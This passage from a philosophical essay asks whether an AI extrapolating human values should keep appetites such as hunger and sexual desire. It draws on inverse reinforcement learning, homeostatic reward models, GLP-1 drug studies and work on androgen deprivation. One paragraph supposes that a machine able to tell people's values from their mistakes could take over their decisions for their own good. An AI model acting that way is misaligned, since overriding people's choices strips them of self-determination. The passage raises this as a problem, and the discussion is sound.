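Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the three explanations in the table are among the simplest. Each consists of the policy plus a very short extra instruction, such as "pick the highest value" or "ignore the values". They also prove that if *(p, R)* explains someone's behaviour, its mirror image *(−p, −R)* explains it too, and is about equally simple. In the mirror image, the person wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her wishes. The proofs are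 limited to reasonable languages because one could invent a language in which the right answer happened to be very short.

They then argue, without proof, that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than any of these. It would have to describe exactly how irrational Alice is in every situation. In one experiment they mention, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people's values must include that difference and thousands more like it.

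This last argument is open to challenge. All three odd explanations contain Alice's complete policy, and perhaps the shortest way to describe a human policy is to write down her real values and her real planner first. A search for the simplest explanation would then find the true one before the odd ones. But the true explanation also separates her mistakes from her wishes, and nobody has found a simple way to infer that separation from her behaviour. The dispute is unresolved, but it does not affect the first theorem, which doesn't rely on simplicity.

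### Assumptions that restrict the answer

An observer who wants to learn Alice's values must therefore assume something about them, or about how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must already share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The related essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* treats this as a habit of interpretation, in which people ascribe preferences to one another in order to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict behaviour.

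The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values. If Alice took the sweet nine times out of ten, eating it would have to be worth about 2.2 units more to her than refusing it, since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. This rules out the possibility that Alice hates sweets. But it also implies that the compulsive eater from Sennett's discussion strongly likes what he wishes he could stop doing, because it treats his systematic mistakes as random.

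Even a perfectly rational person leaves some ambiguity, though of a milder kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula. If *r(s, a)* is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *β* is the discount factor, then behaviour cannot distinguish *r* from

*r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)*

where *s′* is the next situation, *E* here means the expected value, and *h* is any function at all. This amounts to paying someone a bonus on entering a room and taking it back, with interest, when she leaves. The payments cancel, so she behaves as before. More data does not remove the ambiguity, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises, but adding a restriction for each situation does, for example by setting the value of refusing a sweet at zero. None of these equivalent reward functions would turn a rational sweet-lover into a sweet-hater.

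People also learn what they like, and someone still learning will make poor choices by her own standards. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer could infer such a person's preferences from her behaviour. The observer still has to assume something about how she learns, and they consider two options. Either her behaviour converges on noisy rationality, or she has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time. Under each assumption, they either prove guarantees for inference methods or show that such guarantees are impossible.

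In practice, AI developers mostly rely on the simplest assumption, that a person's choices reflect what she really prefers. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) observes that companies and researchers train AI systems directly on people's comparisons between answers, which presupposes this. Research on imperfect demonstrators usually allows for mistakes, but treats them as temporary and expects more data to clear them up. This might suit Lonnie, who comes to like clear drinks after a few bad nights, but not the compulsive eater.

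Looking inside an agent may also help to work out what it wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice staying in a poker hand against Bob. She might want his money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that she will probably lose. She acts the same either way, but a program that estimated her chances from the cards would look different from one that estimated them from Bob's behaviour. This method works only if the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no such labels.

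A machine that separated people's values from their mistakes would create another problem. Alice's mistakes by definition make her worse off, so the machine could often get a better result, by her own values, by taking over her decisions. The paper acknowledges that its formalism does not yet account for mental integrity or self-determination. The problem makes Goetz's insistence that human errors are part of human values seem less eccentric, because people do want to make some of their own mistakes.

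### Which premises the theorem supports

The theorem strongly supports the fourth premise, because even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour, in every situation the model contains, does not determine her values. It only partly supports the third premise. No rule for telling preferences from errors follows from behaviour alone, but people can still adopt a consistent rule on other grounds. Noisy rationality is one such rule, though it gives the wrong result for the compulsive eater.

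The theorem does not support the first premise, because it starts by dividing a person into a planner and a reward function, and Goetz denies that anyone can make this division in a brain. It also counts against his claim that the only preferences we can determine unambiguously are the ones people implement. If by "preferences" he means more than the behaviour itself, the theorem shows that those are ambiguous too.

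The theorem also doesn't deal specifically with new environments, since Alice's values are already undetermined in her own kitchen. Armstrong later took up that problem under the name "model splintering", which he describes in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) as what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. His example is the ether, which physicists once believed in and then abandoned. Goetz's robot snakes are another example. For our ancestors, "looks like a snake" implied "may be poisonous", but in his imagined world it no longer does. Armstrong treats extending such concepts as a research problem, whereas Goetz thinks it has no right answer.

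The theorem gives step 6 some support, because copying a whole person copies her true values even if we don't know what they are. But on Goetz's own first premise the environment is part of the value, so producing more humans would not be enough without also reproducing their surroundings. He nearly admits this when he blames today's ethical disagreements on attempts to extend ancestral values into a man-made world. If moving into that world has already changed human values, neither producing more humans nor preserving human bodies will keep those values fixed.

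### A rest home for humans

In the comments on his essay, Goetz wrote that the designers of an AI with human values would have to make it like fatty, sugary and salty tastes, which seemed odd to him. Michael Vassar replied that the AI shouldn't like sugary tastes itself, but "should like us to experience sugary tastes". Such an AI wouldn't have to hold human values in a brain unlike ours, because humans would go on holding them. But it would still have to work out what people would want in new environments.

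Vassar suggested that the machine could weigh the preferences people would have in the various environments they might create. Goetz compared this to trying to improve an estimate of where an asteroid is now by simulating its future path and tracing it backwards. The simulation contains only what we put into it. His comparison seems right if the aim is to discover a preference that already exists, but it is less persuasive if people form new preferences when they meet new things, as they do with unfamiliar food, because a good simulation could show what they would come to want.

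Goetz conceded that Vassar's main point held for a machine that runs the world on humanity's behalf. He said he had been thinking of machines with human values of their own, which he considered a much better and safer plan. He found Vassar's version dismal because a machine with total control and no aim except satisfying people would turn the universe into "a rest home for humans", full of creatures who enjoy fat, sugar and salt much as we do. He thought it wasteful to give people impulses and then make sure that acting on them achieved nothing. He compared this to building a car with extra controls that aren't connected to anything, and another commenter asked what the car was then supposed to do.

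The most direct challenge came from a commenter who asked why an AI that maximised human utility would build such a rest home if doing so made the future worse than it could be. Goetz replied that "human utility" could mean either sex and chocolate or complexity and continual novelty. He also asked what would happen to the humans in the meantime, since their values might diverge from the ones the machine had extrapolated if they kept developing. The commenter answered that if Goetz wanted values to keep changing, an AI designed to fulfil humanity's desires should let that happen. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal allows for this, because humanity's wishes can change the procedure itself. Goetz's objection would apply to a machine that extrapolated people's values once without accounting for later changes.

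### The fear of a fixed score

Goetz considered the third claim in his summary the most important, and he had already made it in a satire called *The human problem*. The satire is written as an advice column for gods who design universes as a hobby. The column warns that humans are a common way to ruin a good universe. They are intelligent enough to take control of evolution but not to understand what they are doing. Eventually they decide that all future minds must share their values, and they invent a scoring function that every new mind has to satisfy.

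The scoring causes this problem because the humans describe each proposed mind in a fixed set of symbols, based on the senses and feelings they already have, and define any new symbol in terms of the old ones. A new kind of experience may therefore not appear in the description, and if it does, it adds nothing to the score. Suppose each mind has 10 units of capacity and scores a point for every unit devoted to joy or love. A mind that uses one unit for a new feeling scores 9 and loses to one that scores 10. The universe fills with variations on humans, and a feeling Goetz calls "fleem" never arises.

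A reader posed a three-way dilemma to Goetz, using "woogah" for whatever human values would shut out. If Goetz values woogah, it is already among human values, and an AI that serves them will take it into account. If he doesn't value it, he has no reason to worry. The remaining possibility is that woogah is better by some universal standard that no human could appreciate, and there is no evidence that such a standard exists.

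Another reader objected that the values people write down as safe may differ from the ones they have. A society that fixed its values a few centuries ago might have chosen the seven heavenly virtues, including chastity and temperance. Anyone who later tried to add happiness would have found that it had no value by the list's standards. This is a good objection to a fixed list, and it is Yudkowsky's own reason for not writing one.

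By 2012 the disagreement had narrowed, and Goetz said he objected less to coherent extrapolated volition if it operated "one or two levels meta", on how values should change rather than on the values themselves. But he thought that anyone who cared most about the evolution of values could do little better than keep the ecosystem from collapsing and otherwise leave evolution alone. He cited John Holland's mathematical work on genetic algorithms, which are computer searches modelled on natural selection, as proof that evolution searches optimally. A commenter called classical genetic algorithms a pretty stupid sort of search. Goetz maintained that the result held for a specific definition of "optimal", which he admitted was hard to extract from Holland's book.

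He also doubted that human values were worth preserving as a set. He argued that the most important distinction is between values everyone can satisfy at once, such as physical comfort, and values one person can satisfy only if another fails, such as wanting to be homecoming queen. An alien's wish for comfort would fit into human society more easily than many human ambitions do. The desire for a good meal belongs with comfort, at least when there is enough food. David Friedman had argued that even status is not strictly a contest, since one person can gain it without anyone else losing it.

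Goetz's last argument is that blending everyone's values would produce something worse than any of them. He modelled value systems as neural networks and calculated that a network made by averaging several others has more internal conflict than any of the originals. For example, averaging a driver used to the left side of the road with one used to the right would produce a driver who drives down the middle. But Yudkowsky proposes looking for agreement among people, not averaging them in this way.

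Goetz had the most difficulty explaining what makes one evolved set of values better than another. A commenter asked him to compare a future in which a world government limits births with one that has no such government. Different values would presumably evolve in each, and we cannot choose between the two futures just by deciding to leave evolution alone. Elsewhere Goetz had offered some standards that he said overrode his own terminal values, whatever those were: existence is better than non-existence, consciousness has value, and complexity is good. He may have meant these as the universal standard in the third part of the dilemma. But Goetz is human and cares about these things, so an extrapolation of human values would have to include them.

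## Hunger and the taste for sweet food

Phil Goetz counted the liking for sugar as a true human value. But how much someone likes a sweet thing can change within an hour without any change in her beliefs or principles. The physiologist Michel Cabanac studied this effect and named it alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* (2022) describes one of his experiments, in which fasting people smelled orange syrup repeatedly for an hour and continued to find it pleasant. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over the hour. Cabanac found related effects with tastes and temperatures, and concluded that signals from inside the body can determine whether a sensation is pleasant or unpleasant.

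Hunger complicates extrapolation because the same person will tend to value cake differently before and after lunch, and neither judgment rests on a mistake. An ideally informed adviser would have to know how cake tastes to a hungry person and to a full one, and then say what each has reason to want.

The evidence for alliesthesia is more mixed than Cabanac's experiment suggests. In *Prandial States Modify the Reactivity of the Gustatory Cortex*, 15 healthy volunteers tasted a sugar solution before and after eating. Fasting clearly increased their hunger and how much they wanted the solution, but did not significantly change how much they liked it. A modest change in liking could have gone undetected in such a small sample. Still, the result fits the distinction that *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* (Du, Yang and Chen, 2026) draws between sensing, liking and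 wanting a food. The smell of a bakery, for example, can make a full person want a bun without making the bun any nicer to eat.

Studies of dieting have also produced conflicting results. Early work suggested that long-term dieters, unlike other people, did not find sweetness less pleasant after taking in glucose. Frankham, Gosselin and Cabanac (2005), in *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women*, gave women a sweet sample every three minutes until it became unpleasant, and repeated the test three months into a weight-loss programme. The sweetness became unpleasant sooner in the second test. If sweetness simply tasted better the less energy the body had stored, it should have taken longer to become unpleasant.

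### Reward as a return to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical account of why the same food is worth more to a hungry animal. The body keeps certain quantities, such as glucose and temperature, near a preferred level called a set point. Let *hᵢ* be the current level of quantity *i* and *sᵢ* its set point. The animal's drive is a measure of how far it is from all its set points at once:

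*D = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)*

The numbers *n* and *m* control how sharply the drive rises with distance. The reward from a meal is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If the meal adds *k* units to a single quantity *h*, then

*r = D(h) − D(h + k)*

When there is only one quantity, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 10 units.

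| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 95 | 105 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal, worthless to a slightly hungry one and unpleasant to a full one. The reward also depends on the meal's size. For an animal at level 80, a meal of 20 units gives a reward of 400, the most possible at that level, while a meal of 30 units gives only 300 because it takes the animal past the target level of 100.

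The model also reproduces the way one need lowers the reward for meeting another. If the animal at level 80 is equally short of water, the meal reduces its drive from √(20⁴ + 20⁴) to √(10⁴ + 20⁴), a reward of about 153, roughly half what it would be without the thirst. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in a similar way.

Animals sometimes act before a shortage occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance. Eating before the body is depleted also makes sense, because it prevents a shortage.

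### Why making people hungry gains nothing

The model makes precise the earlier point that an AI would not benefit people merely by creating appetites and satisfying them. Suppose a machine lets a man's level fall from 100 to 80 and then feeds him until it returns to 100. He loses 400 units of reward during the fall and gains 400 from eating, so his total is zero. If he discounts later rewards, so that the meal counts for only 90% of its value at the start of the morning, his total is −40. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, given discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

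Reward in this sense is a signal that guides learning, and a person's wellbeing may include much that it omits. Keramati and Gutkin also suppose that very tasty food earns a bonus, *T*, that doesn't depend on need. With *T* = 150, the meal in the last row of the table earns 50 instead of −100, so the animal keeps eating when it is full. In their simulations, animals with access to this food settled at a level above the set point. They use the bonus to explain overeating, but it also allows for a person who enjoys a pudding she doesn't need. If there is a reason to preserve appetites, it is more likely to be something like this bonus than the relief of a shortage.

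### What the sweet taste is for

An animal cannot wait for digestion to find out how nourishing a food is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that it estimates the nourishment from the taste and smell, and that this estimate determines the reward. The actual nourishment determines the effect on the body. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy. If an animal at level 80 mistakes it for a 10-unit meal, the animal gets a reward of 300 and stays at 80. Food delivered into a vein raises the level from 80 to 90 but gives no reward.

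An experiment on thirsty animals shows the same separation. They first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Animals in the first group switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had drunk enough. Those in the second group never took an interest in it, so it was the sensation of drinking that made the key worth pecking. But when researchers varied how much water arrived by each route, the animals stopped working after the same total amount, which shows that the water in the body ended the thirst.

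Animals do not choose food by flavour alone. An article in Scientific American describes mice with a genetic mutation that prevented them from tasting sweetness. At first they showed no preference for sugar water over plain water. After six days of alternating access to the two, they drank more of the sugar water, apparently because they had learned what it did for them. *Ingestive Classics*, a survey from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, reports that hungry mice came to prefer a flavour that researchers had paired with stomach infusions of a substance resembling glucose, although the substance gave them no energy. They did not come to prefer a flavour paired with fructose, even though fructose did give them energy. The likely explanation is a sensor in the gut that binds to glucose but not to fructose.

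A taste for sweetness therefore has at least two parts, a response to flavour and a response to what the gut detects, and neither reliably measures nourishment. This makes it hard to say what someone with a sweet tooth really wants, as Goetz argued. But both are responses to signals, so anything that produced the right signals would satisfy them, whether or not it was nourishing.

### Must the regulated quantity be biological?

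In the model, hunger requires a quantity that can drift from its set point, and an animal that never ran short would have no use for food. The quantity is not specified in the equations, so the model need not be limited to animals. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same scheme to artificial agents with a simulated internal state. A robot that tried to keep its battery at 100% would also fit the model. If the battery were at 80%, charging it by 10 percentage points would give the robot a reward of 300.

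The model describes what guides behaviour but does not cover experience, so it leaves open whether such a robot would feel hungry. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can have feelings will say that the robot has the mechanism of hunger but does not feel hungry. That claim about consciousness needs its own argument, because the fact that hunger involves a regulated quantity does not support it.

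Some physiologists think that what looks like a set point is only the level at which opposing processes happen to balance, not a fixed target stored in the brain. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a balance mathematically as a set point, so the dispute makes no difference to the equations.

On this account, hunger is a conditional desire, like thirst. If someone would dislike having a body that never ran short of nourishment, her objection comes from some other desire, such as wanting to cook for her family, and not from hunger.

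### People who have lost their appetite

Confronting hunger with facts, as in Richard Brandt's test of desires, has little effect on it, but drugs can reduce it greatly. Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), liraglutide (Saxenda) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro) imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, which reduces appetite. Millions of people now take these drugs, so researchers have an unusual chance to ask people who have experienced both more and less hunger whether they are glad of the change.

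These drugs clearly change how people eat. *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* (2025), a randomised trial, compared 37 people on tirzepatide with 38 on liraglutide and 39 on a placebo. The tirzepatide group initially ate about 930 kcal at lunch. Their intake fell by about 530 kcal more than the placebo group's after three weeks, and by about 690 kcal more after six weeks. The liraglutide group's intake fell by about 290 kcal more than the placebo group's after three weeks. People on tirzepatide also reported less desire for sweet, salty and fatty food before they ate. *Nutritional priorities to support GLP‐1 therapy for obesity* (2025), a joint advisory from four American medical and nutrition societies, reports that these drugs reduced energy intake by 16% to 39% compared with a placebo across a range of studies.

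Trials like these measure how much people eat, but finding out whether patients welcome the change requires asking them. In *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, Chong, Ko and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 patients of a specialist obesity service, nearly all of them on Ozempic. Sixteen were still losing weight, after an average of five and a half months of treatment, and 15 had reached a stable weight, after an average of 17 months. Everyone in the first group felt less hunger than before or none. Many were relieved that their "food noise", the constant thoughts about food between meals, had ended, and some now forgot to eat. In the second group, hunger had partly returned for five people, and some said the food noise had too, usually in a weaker form.

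A smaller before-and-after study had similar results. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* (2026) followed 38 adults for three months. Their cravings for sweet and savoury food fell, and 84% said they were eating much smaller portions. The study had no control group and used an unvalidated questionnaire, so it adds only a little to the trial's evidence.

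### Relief and regret

The relief is real, but it is weaker evidence about hunger than it seems. *Food Noise* (Fernandes, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition that covers only thoughts about food that the person finds unwanted or distressing, and people will naturally be glad to lose such thoughts. Measurement is also at an early stage. *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) finds two published questionnaires for food noise, neither of which has yet been shown to track the effects of treatment well.

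Food noise also differs from an ordinary appetite for dinner. The difference is clearest in people with hypothalamic obesity, in whom a part of the brain that regulates hunger doesn't work properly. In *Semaglutide treatment in hypothalamic obesity* (2025), a two-year study, one patient described losing an "endless hunger" and feeling full for the first time. Another now waited 20 or 30 minutes after a first plate to see if they were still hungry. These patients were glad that their hunger had begun to rise and fall with what they ate. This is some evidence that people value an appetite that works, but it isn't evidence that they would like to have no appetite.

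Some of the patients whom Chong and colleagues interviewed regretted a different loss, that of their enjoyment of food. One said that a piece of toast "tasted like cardboard". Most of these complaints came from people who felt sick on the drug. Some patients without nausea enjoyed food more than before, because they ate more slowly. Du and colleagues find no consistent evidence that GLP-1 drugs damage the sense of taste. They think the drugs more probably change how much people value food and how strongly it tempts them.

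Some people can lose the craving and keep the pleasure, while others lose both. The patients who eat less and enjoy their food more have something close to what a thoughtful person might choose. Thirty-one interviews are too few to establish that their preference is typical, but if it is, extrapolation would keep the enjoyment of food and discard much of the compulsion to seek it.

COVID-19 allows another comparison, because it left many people without a normal sense of smell. Smell supplies much of the flavour of food, so someone who loses it can stop enjoying meals while still getting hungry and needing nourishment. A woman who eats enough but misses the taste of coffee wants something other than nourishment. Her regret would be evidence that she values flavour for its own sake, but would have no bearing on whether she would be sorry to lose her hunger.

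### Why these people are not ideal reflectors

People on GLP-1 drugs, unlike most people, have lived with two different appetites, but they are still far from the ideally informed adviser that Railton imagined. Most wanted to lose weight before they began. *Patients' experiences with GLP1-RAs* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that patients will accept even severe physical effects in return for weight loss, and that they mainly praise the weight loss rather than the drug. Someone who is delighted with her new weight may not have a separate opinion about her old hunger.

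Social pressure may distort the judgement too. *Beyond the prescription* (2025) argues that hostility towards fat people has made a normal bodily response look like a defect that needs medicine. It quotes a Danish Saxenda user who would decide to have some chocolate, look at it and almost vomit, and who enthusiastically described this as proof that the drug worked. It is hard to know whether this person would have welcomed the aversion in a society that did not care about weight.

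The drugs can also affect the faculties people use to judge them. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* (2026) describes three patients who lost interest in things they had previously enjoyed. One called this "the mehs" and said they no longer enjoyed exercise or time with their children. The patients improved on a lower dose, in some cases with an antidepressant as well. Three cases cannot show how common this is or prove that the drug caused it. But if a person in that state reported not missing food, the report would reflect a general loss of interest. Interviews with people still taking a drug will also tend to miss those who disliked it enough to stop, and Chong and colleagues cite a figure of more than 50% who stop within a year.

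People who have lost their sense of smell have the opposite bias. They did not choose the loss, which came with an illness and can leave them unable to notice smoke or spoiled milk. They regret the lost safety as well as the lost pleasure, and their regret may ease as they get used to the change. A fairer test would need people who could turn hunger and flavour up or down separately, without affecting their weight or health, and who had lived with each setting for some time.

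### Do bodies have values of their own?

All of this treats the person as the judge of her appetites, but Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in a 2022 essay that the body also has values that the brain does not represent and cannot report. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it keeps a house within a range of temperatures, and the body has goals in the same sense because it keeps its blood sugar, temperature and much else within a range. Miller calls these goals the body's revealed preferences. He notes that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and 0.5% of its cells, so an AI that served only the brain might be ignoring about 99% of the person.

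Miller's examples have some force. In one, an anorexic teenager says she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her body is close to heart failure from lack of food. Miller asks whether a machine should follow her stated wish or her body's. Another contrasts the brain's wish for doughnuts with the body's need for leafy greens. He says learning what the body needs would take detailed biology, because organs such as the liver can't answer questions.

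But regulating a state is not the same as valuing it. If keeping something within a range were enough to create a value, we would owe something to a thermostat and would have to justify turning down the heating. Dobson, a reader who replied to the essay, accepted that a thermostat might have goals but said it does not understand them. He thought the body matters because a person's experience depends on it.

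Obesity is a difficult case for Miller's view. When a person diets, the body defends its existing weight by increasing hunger, even if that weight is making the person ill. On Miller's account, this looks like a bodily preference for staying heavy, which patients on semaglutide are overriding. He could reply that the body's deeper goal is to survive, and that it defends the wrong weight by mistake. But he would then need a way to tell the body's preferences from its errors, and Goetz said nobody had one.

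Miller would look for the answer by asking what each mechanism evolved to do. That identifies a function but doesn't show that anyone should care about it. Miller himself observes that the ovaries and testes are what matter for passing on genes, and few people would decide how to live on that basis. Philosophers more often use evolution to cast doubt on values than to establish them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to challenge our grounds for trusting them.

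Miller is right that an AI needs to know a great deal about bodies, as the case of the anorexic girl shows, but Railton's approach already handles her case. If she were well informed and free of the illness, she would presumably want herself to eat, as Lonnie-Plus wanted Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The facts about her heart matter because of what they mean for her, and we don't need to attribute wishes to the heart itself. Miller also allows that people might want the brain to prevail over the body in some cases, such as that of a dying patient who is in severe pain but whose body is still working to stay alive.

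Miller's argument also doesn't require human bodies to continue. He strongly dislikes the idea that a future of minds without bodies would be a victory. But he says that if people moved their minds onto computers in orbit, those computers would be their new bodies, with their own bodily values for an AI to protect. By that standard, an AI has to protect whatever a mind runs on, whether or not it is made of flesh.

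## Sexual desire

A person who stops eating dies within weeks, but people can go without sex for life, and some of them live well and don't miss it. The set-point model of hunger fits sexual desire poorly because going without sex doesn't leave the body short of anything it needs. Sexual desire is also often for another person, who has desires too. An AI could feed a hungry man without involving anyone else, but if he wants a particular woman to want him, it can't satisfy that desire unless she does.

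People can live without sexual desire, so it is easier to imagine ideal reflection removing it. Some influential thinkers believed that a better person would have little need for it.

### The philosopher and the risen body

Plato's *Phaedo*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1914, takes place in the prison where Socrates is about to drink poison. Socrates asks his friend Simmias whether a philosopher would care much about the pleasures of eating and drinking, or those of love, and Simmias says he would not. Socrates complains that the body constantly needs feeding, falls ill, fills people with passions and fears, drives them to war for money, and interrupts them when they do find time to think. He admits that most people believe a man who takes no part in bodily pleasures doesn't deserve to live.

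Some scholars think Socrates wants philosophers only to attach no value to bodily pleasures, so they could still enjoy dinner without valuing it. Ebrey (2017), in *The Asceticism of the Phaedo*, argues that Socrates wants them to avoid such pleasures as far as possible, because feeling a pleasure changes what a person values. Someone who enjoys cake comes to believe that cake is worth pursuing. Socrates compares the soul to a prisoner whose own desires make him an accomplice in his imprisonment.

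An appetite can bias any test that asks people whether they are glad to have it. A man's sex drive may be the reason he says he would hate to lose it. Someone who has lost his sex drive may be no better a judge, since he would be assessing a life unlike his own. But Socrates' complaint that the body distracts us applies less to an idealised person, who has all the time and clarity he needs. The rest of his argument depends on his belief that the soul's proper aim is truth and that it pursues truth best without a body.

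In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas believed that the dead would rise with bodies of flesh and bone but without bodily appetites. *Of God and His Creatures*, an abridged English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, contains his argument that they will neither eat nor have sex. He reasoned that food replaces what a perishable body loses, and a risen body loses nothing. He also held that sex exists to produce children, and by then the number of the saved will be complete.

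Aquinas considers whether risen people might eat and have sex purely for pleasure. He replies that nature attached pleasure to these acts so that animals would bother to perform them. He argues that performing them only for the pleasure reverses the proper order, and that the risen will live in perfect order. He also thinks it ridiculous to seek pleasures we share with animals when the vision of God is available.

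The first reply depends on the principle that a desire's underlying purpose is what matters, which Phil Goetz's contraception example has already put in doubt. The second reply relies instead on the fact that people lose interest in one pleasure when they find a much greater one. But it works only if the greater pleasure exists and excludes the lesser one.

Aquinas adds that resurrected men and women will still have their sexual organs, because a human body would be incomplete without them. A machine that followed his view could therefore preserve human bodies forever without their appetites.

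### Men who lose the desire

Many prostate cancers depend on testosterone, so doctors often suppress the hormone, a treatment called androgen deprivation. In *Impact of neoadjuvant relugolix on patient-reported sexual function and bother*, Hsueh, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) followed 87 men (median age 72) who took a testosterone-suppressing drug before radiotherapy, typically for four to five months. Their average score for overall sexual function fell from 48.1 to 17.6 out of 100, and the proportion who could have an erection firm enough for intercourse fell from 46% to 10%. The questionnaire didn't measure desire itself, but the paper cites a meta-analysis of nine studies which found that androgen deprivation makes reduced libido almost six times as likely.

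Surprisingly, the men weren't clearly more troubled than before. Before treatment, 59% called their sexual function a moderate or big problem, and afterwards 50% did. (The paper's abstract describes a slight increase in bother, but its figures show a slight decrease. The change was not statistically significant.)

One possible explanation is that sexual desire is conditional in Parfit's sense. A man who wants sex and can't have it is frustrated, but if he stops wanting it, the frustration may end too. *Adverse Effects of Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that men who have lost their libido often have little motivation to seek treatment for their erections, which fits this explanation. However, most of the men in Hsueh and colleagues' study already had erectile problems, and their doctors had told them the effects should be temporary. Younger men, and men with better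 sexual function beforehand, tend to mind more.

Some patients mind losing sexual desire very much. *Threat of Sexual Disqualification* reports a survey and interviews with gay and bisexual men who had had prostate cancer, not all of whom were on hormone treatment. Of those surveyed, 58% rated their recent sexual desire as absent, very poor or fair, and 65% said their level of desire was a problem. Gordon, a 56-year-old bisexual man, called feeling no sexuality at all "a profound change in identity". He said that asking him whether he had tried sexual aids was like asking a double amputee about his fingernails.

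Gordon had lost his sexual desire and was angry about it. He still wanted to be someone with sexual desire, so an active sex drive can't have been producing that wish. His case counts against Socrates' suspicion that people value such appetites only while under their influence, but doesn't fully answer it. Gordon may have kept values he formed during decades of having the appetite, or absorbed other people's ideas about virility.

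The loss also affects partners. In *The experiences and needs of couples affected by prostate cancer*, a wife in her late forties who still felt very sexually active said she felt "almost like a widow". Removing a husband's desire may end his frustration but leave his wife frustrated. Some couples lose the desire together. *Sexuality in the light of awareness of approaching mortality* quotes a woman with pancreatic cancer who wasn't bothered by the end of her sex life and said her husband felt no need for sex when he saw her suffering. Many of the men in *Life after prostate cancer treatment* said they had grown closer to their partners, though partly by trying to resume physical intimacy.

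### Adding testosterone

Suppressing testosterone has a large effect on sexual desire, while adding more has a modest one. *Testosterone Treatment and Sexual Function in Men* reports a randomised trial in men aged 50 to 74 who had large waists and either type 2 diabetes or early signs of it. They received testosterone or a placebo for two years, alongside a lifestyle programme. The proportion whose sexual desire rose by a clinically significant amount was 10 percentage points higher with testosterone. The benefit didn't depend on a man's starting testosterone level.

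The men's starting testosterone levels also did not predict their sexual function. *Day-to-day associations between testosterone, sexual desire and courtship efforts in young men* finds that most studies comparing men's natural testosterone with their desire show no significant relationship. Removing nearly all of a man's testosterone will probably reduce his desire, but his ordinary level is a poor predictor of how much he wants sex.

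*The role of testosterone in male sexual function* describes a two-year randomised trial of dihydrotestosterone in 114 healthy older men. This hormone acts strongly on the same receptors as testosterone, but the body can't convert it into oestrogen. Surprisingly, the men's desire fell, then recovered when the treatment stopped. The review concludes that researchers still don't know whether testosterone increases desire by acting on those receptors in the brain.

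These studies concern men, most of them past middle age, and might not apply to women. They show that sexual desire can change a great deal without any change in what someone knows. Like hunger, sexual desire probably passes Brandt's test easily. The studies also show that the instruction to find "what he would want if he knew more" is incomplete, because a perfectly informed man with normal hormones might want different things from one with almost no testosterone. Anyone who extrapolates a man's values has to decide which body chemistry the idealised man has, and more information about sex won't settle that.

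### Asexuality and the role of distress

About 1% of the more than 18,000 people in a British survey said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone, according to Anthony Bogaert's 2004 analysis. In 2010 Lori Brotto and colleagues published a questionnaire study of 187 members of an online community for asexual people. The members' sexual response was lower than average, but this did not distress them, and their relations with other people were in the normal range. People who join such a community are probably more comfortable with being asexual than those who don't, so the study can't show how asexual people feel in general.

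The asexual men in Brotto's study masturbated about as often as other men. A bodily urge can therefore exist without attraction to anybody, and people might, on reflection, want to keep one and not the other. For example, someone could be glad to lose an urge that interrupts his work and still want to fall in love.

The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 2013, allows clinicians to diagnose a disorder of low sexual desire only if the lack of desire causes the person significant distress. It also tells them not to make the diagnosis when asexuality better explains the lack of desire. People vary widely in how much they want sex, and no particular amount is correct. Without the distress requirement, doctors would diagnose healthy people just for wanting sex less than others do.

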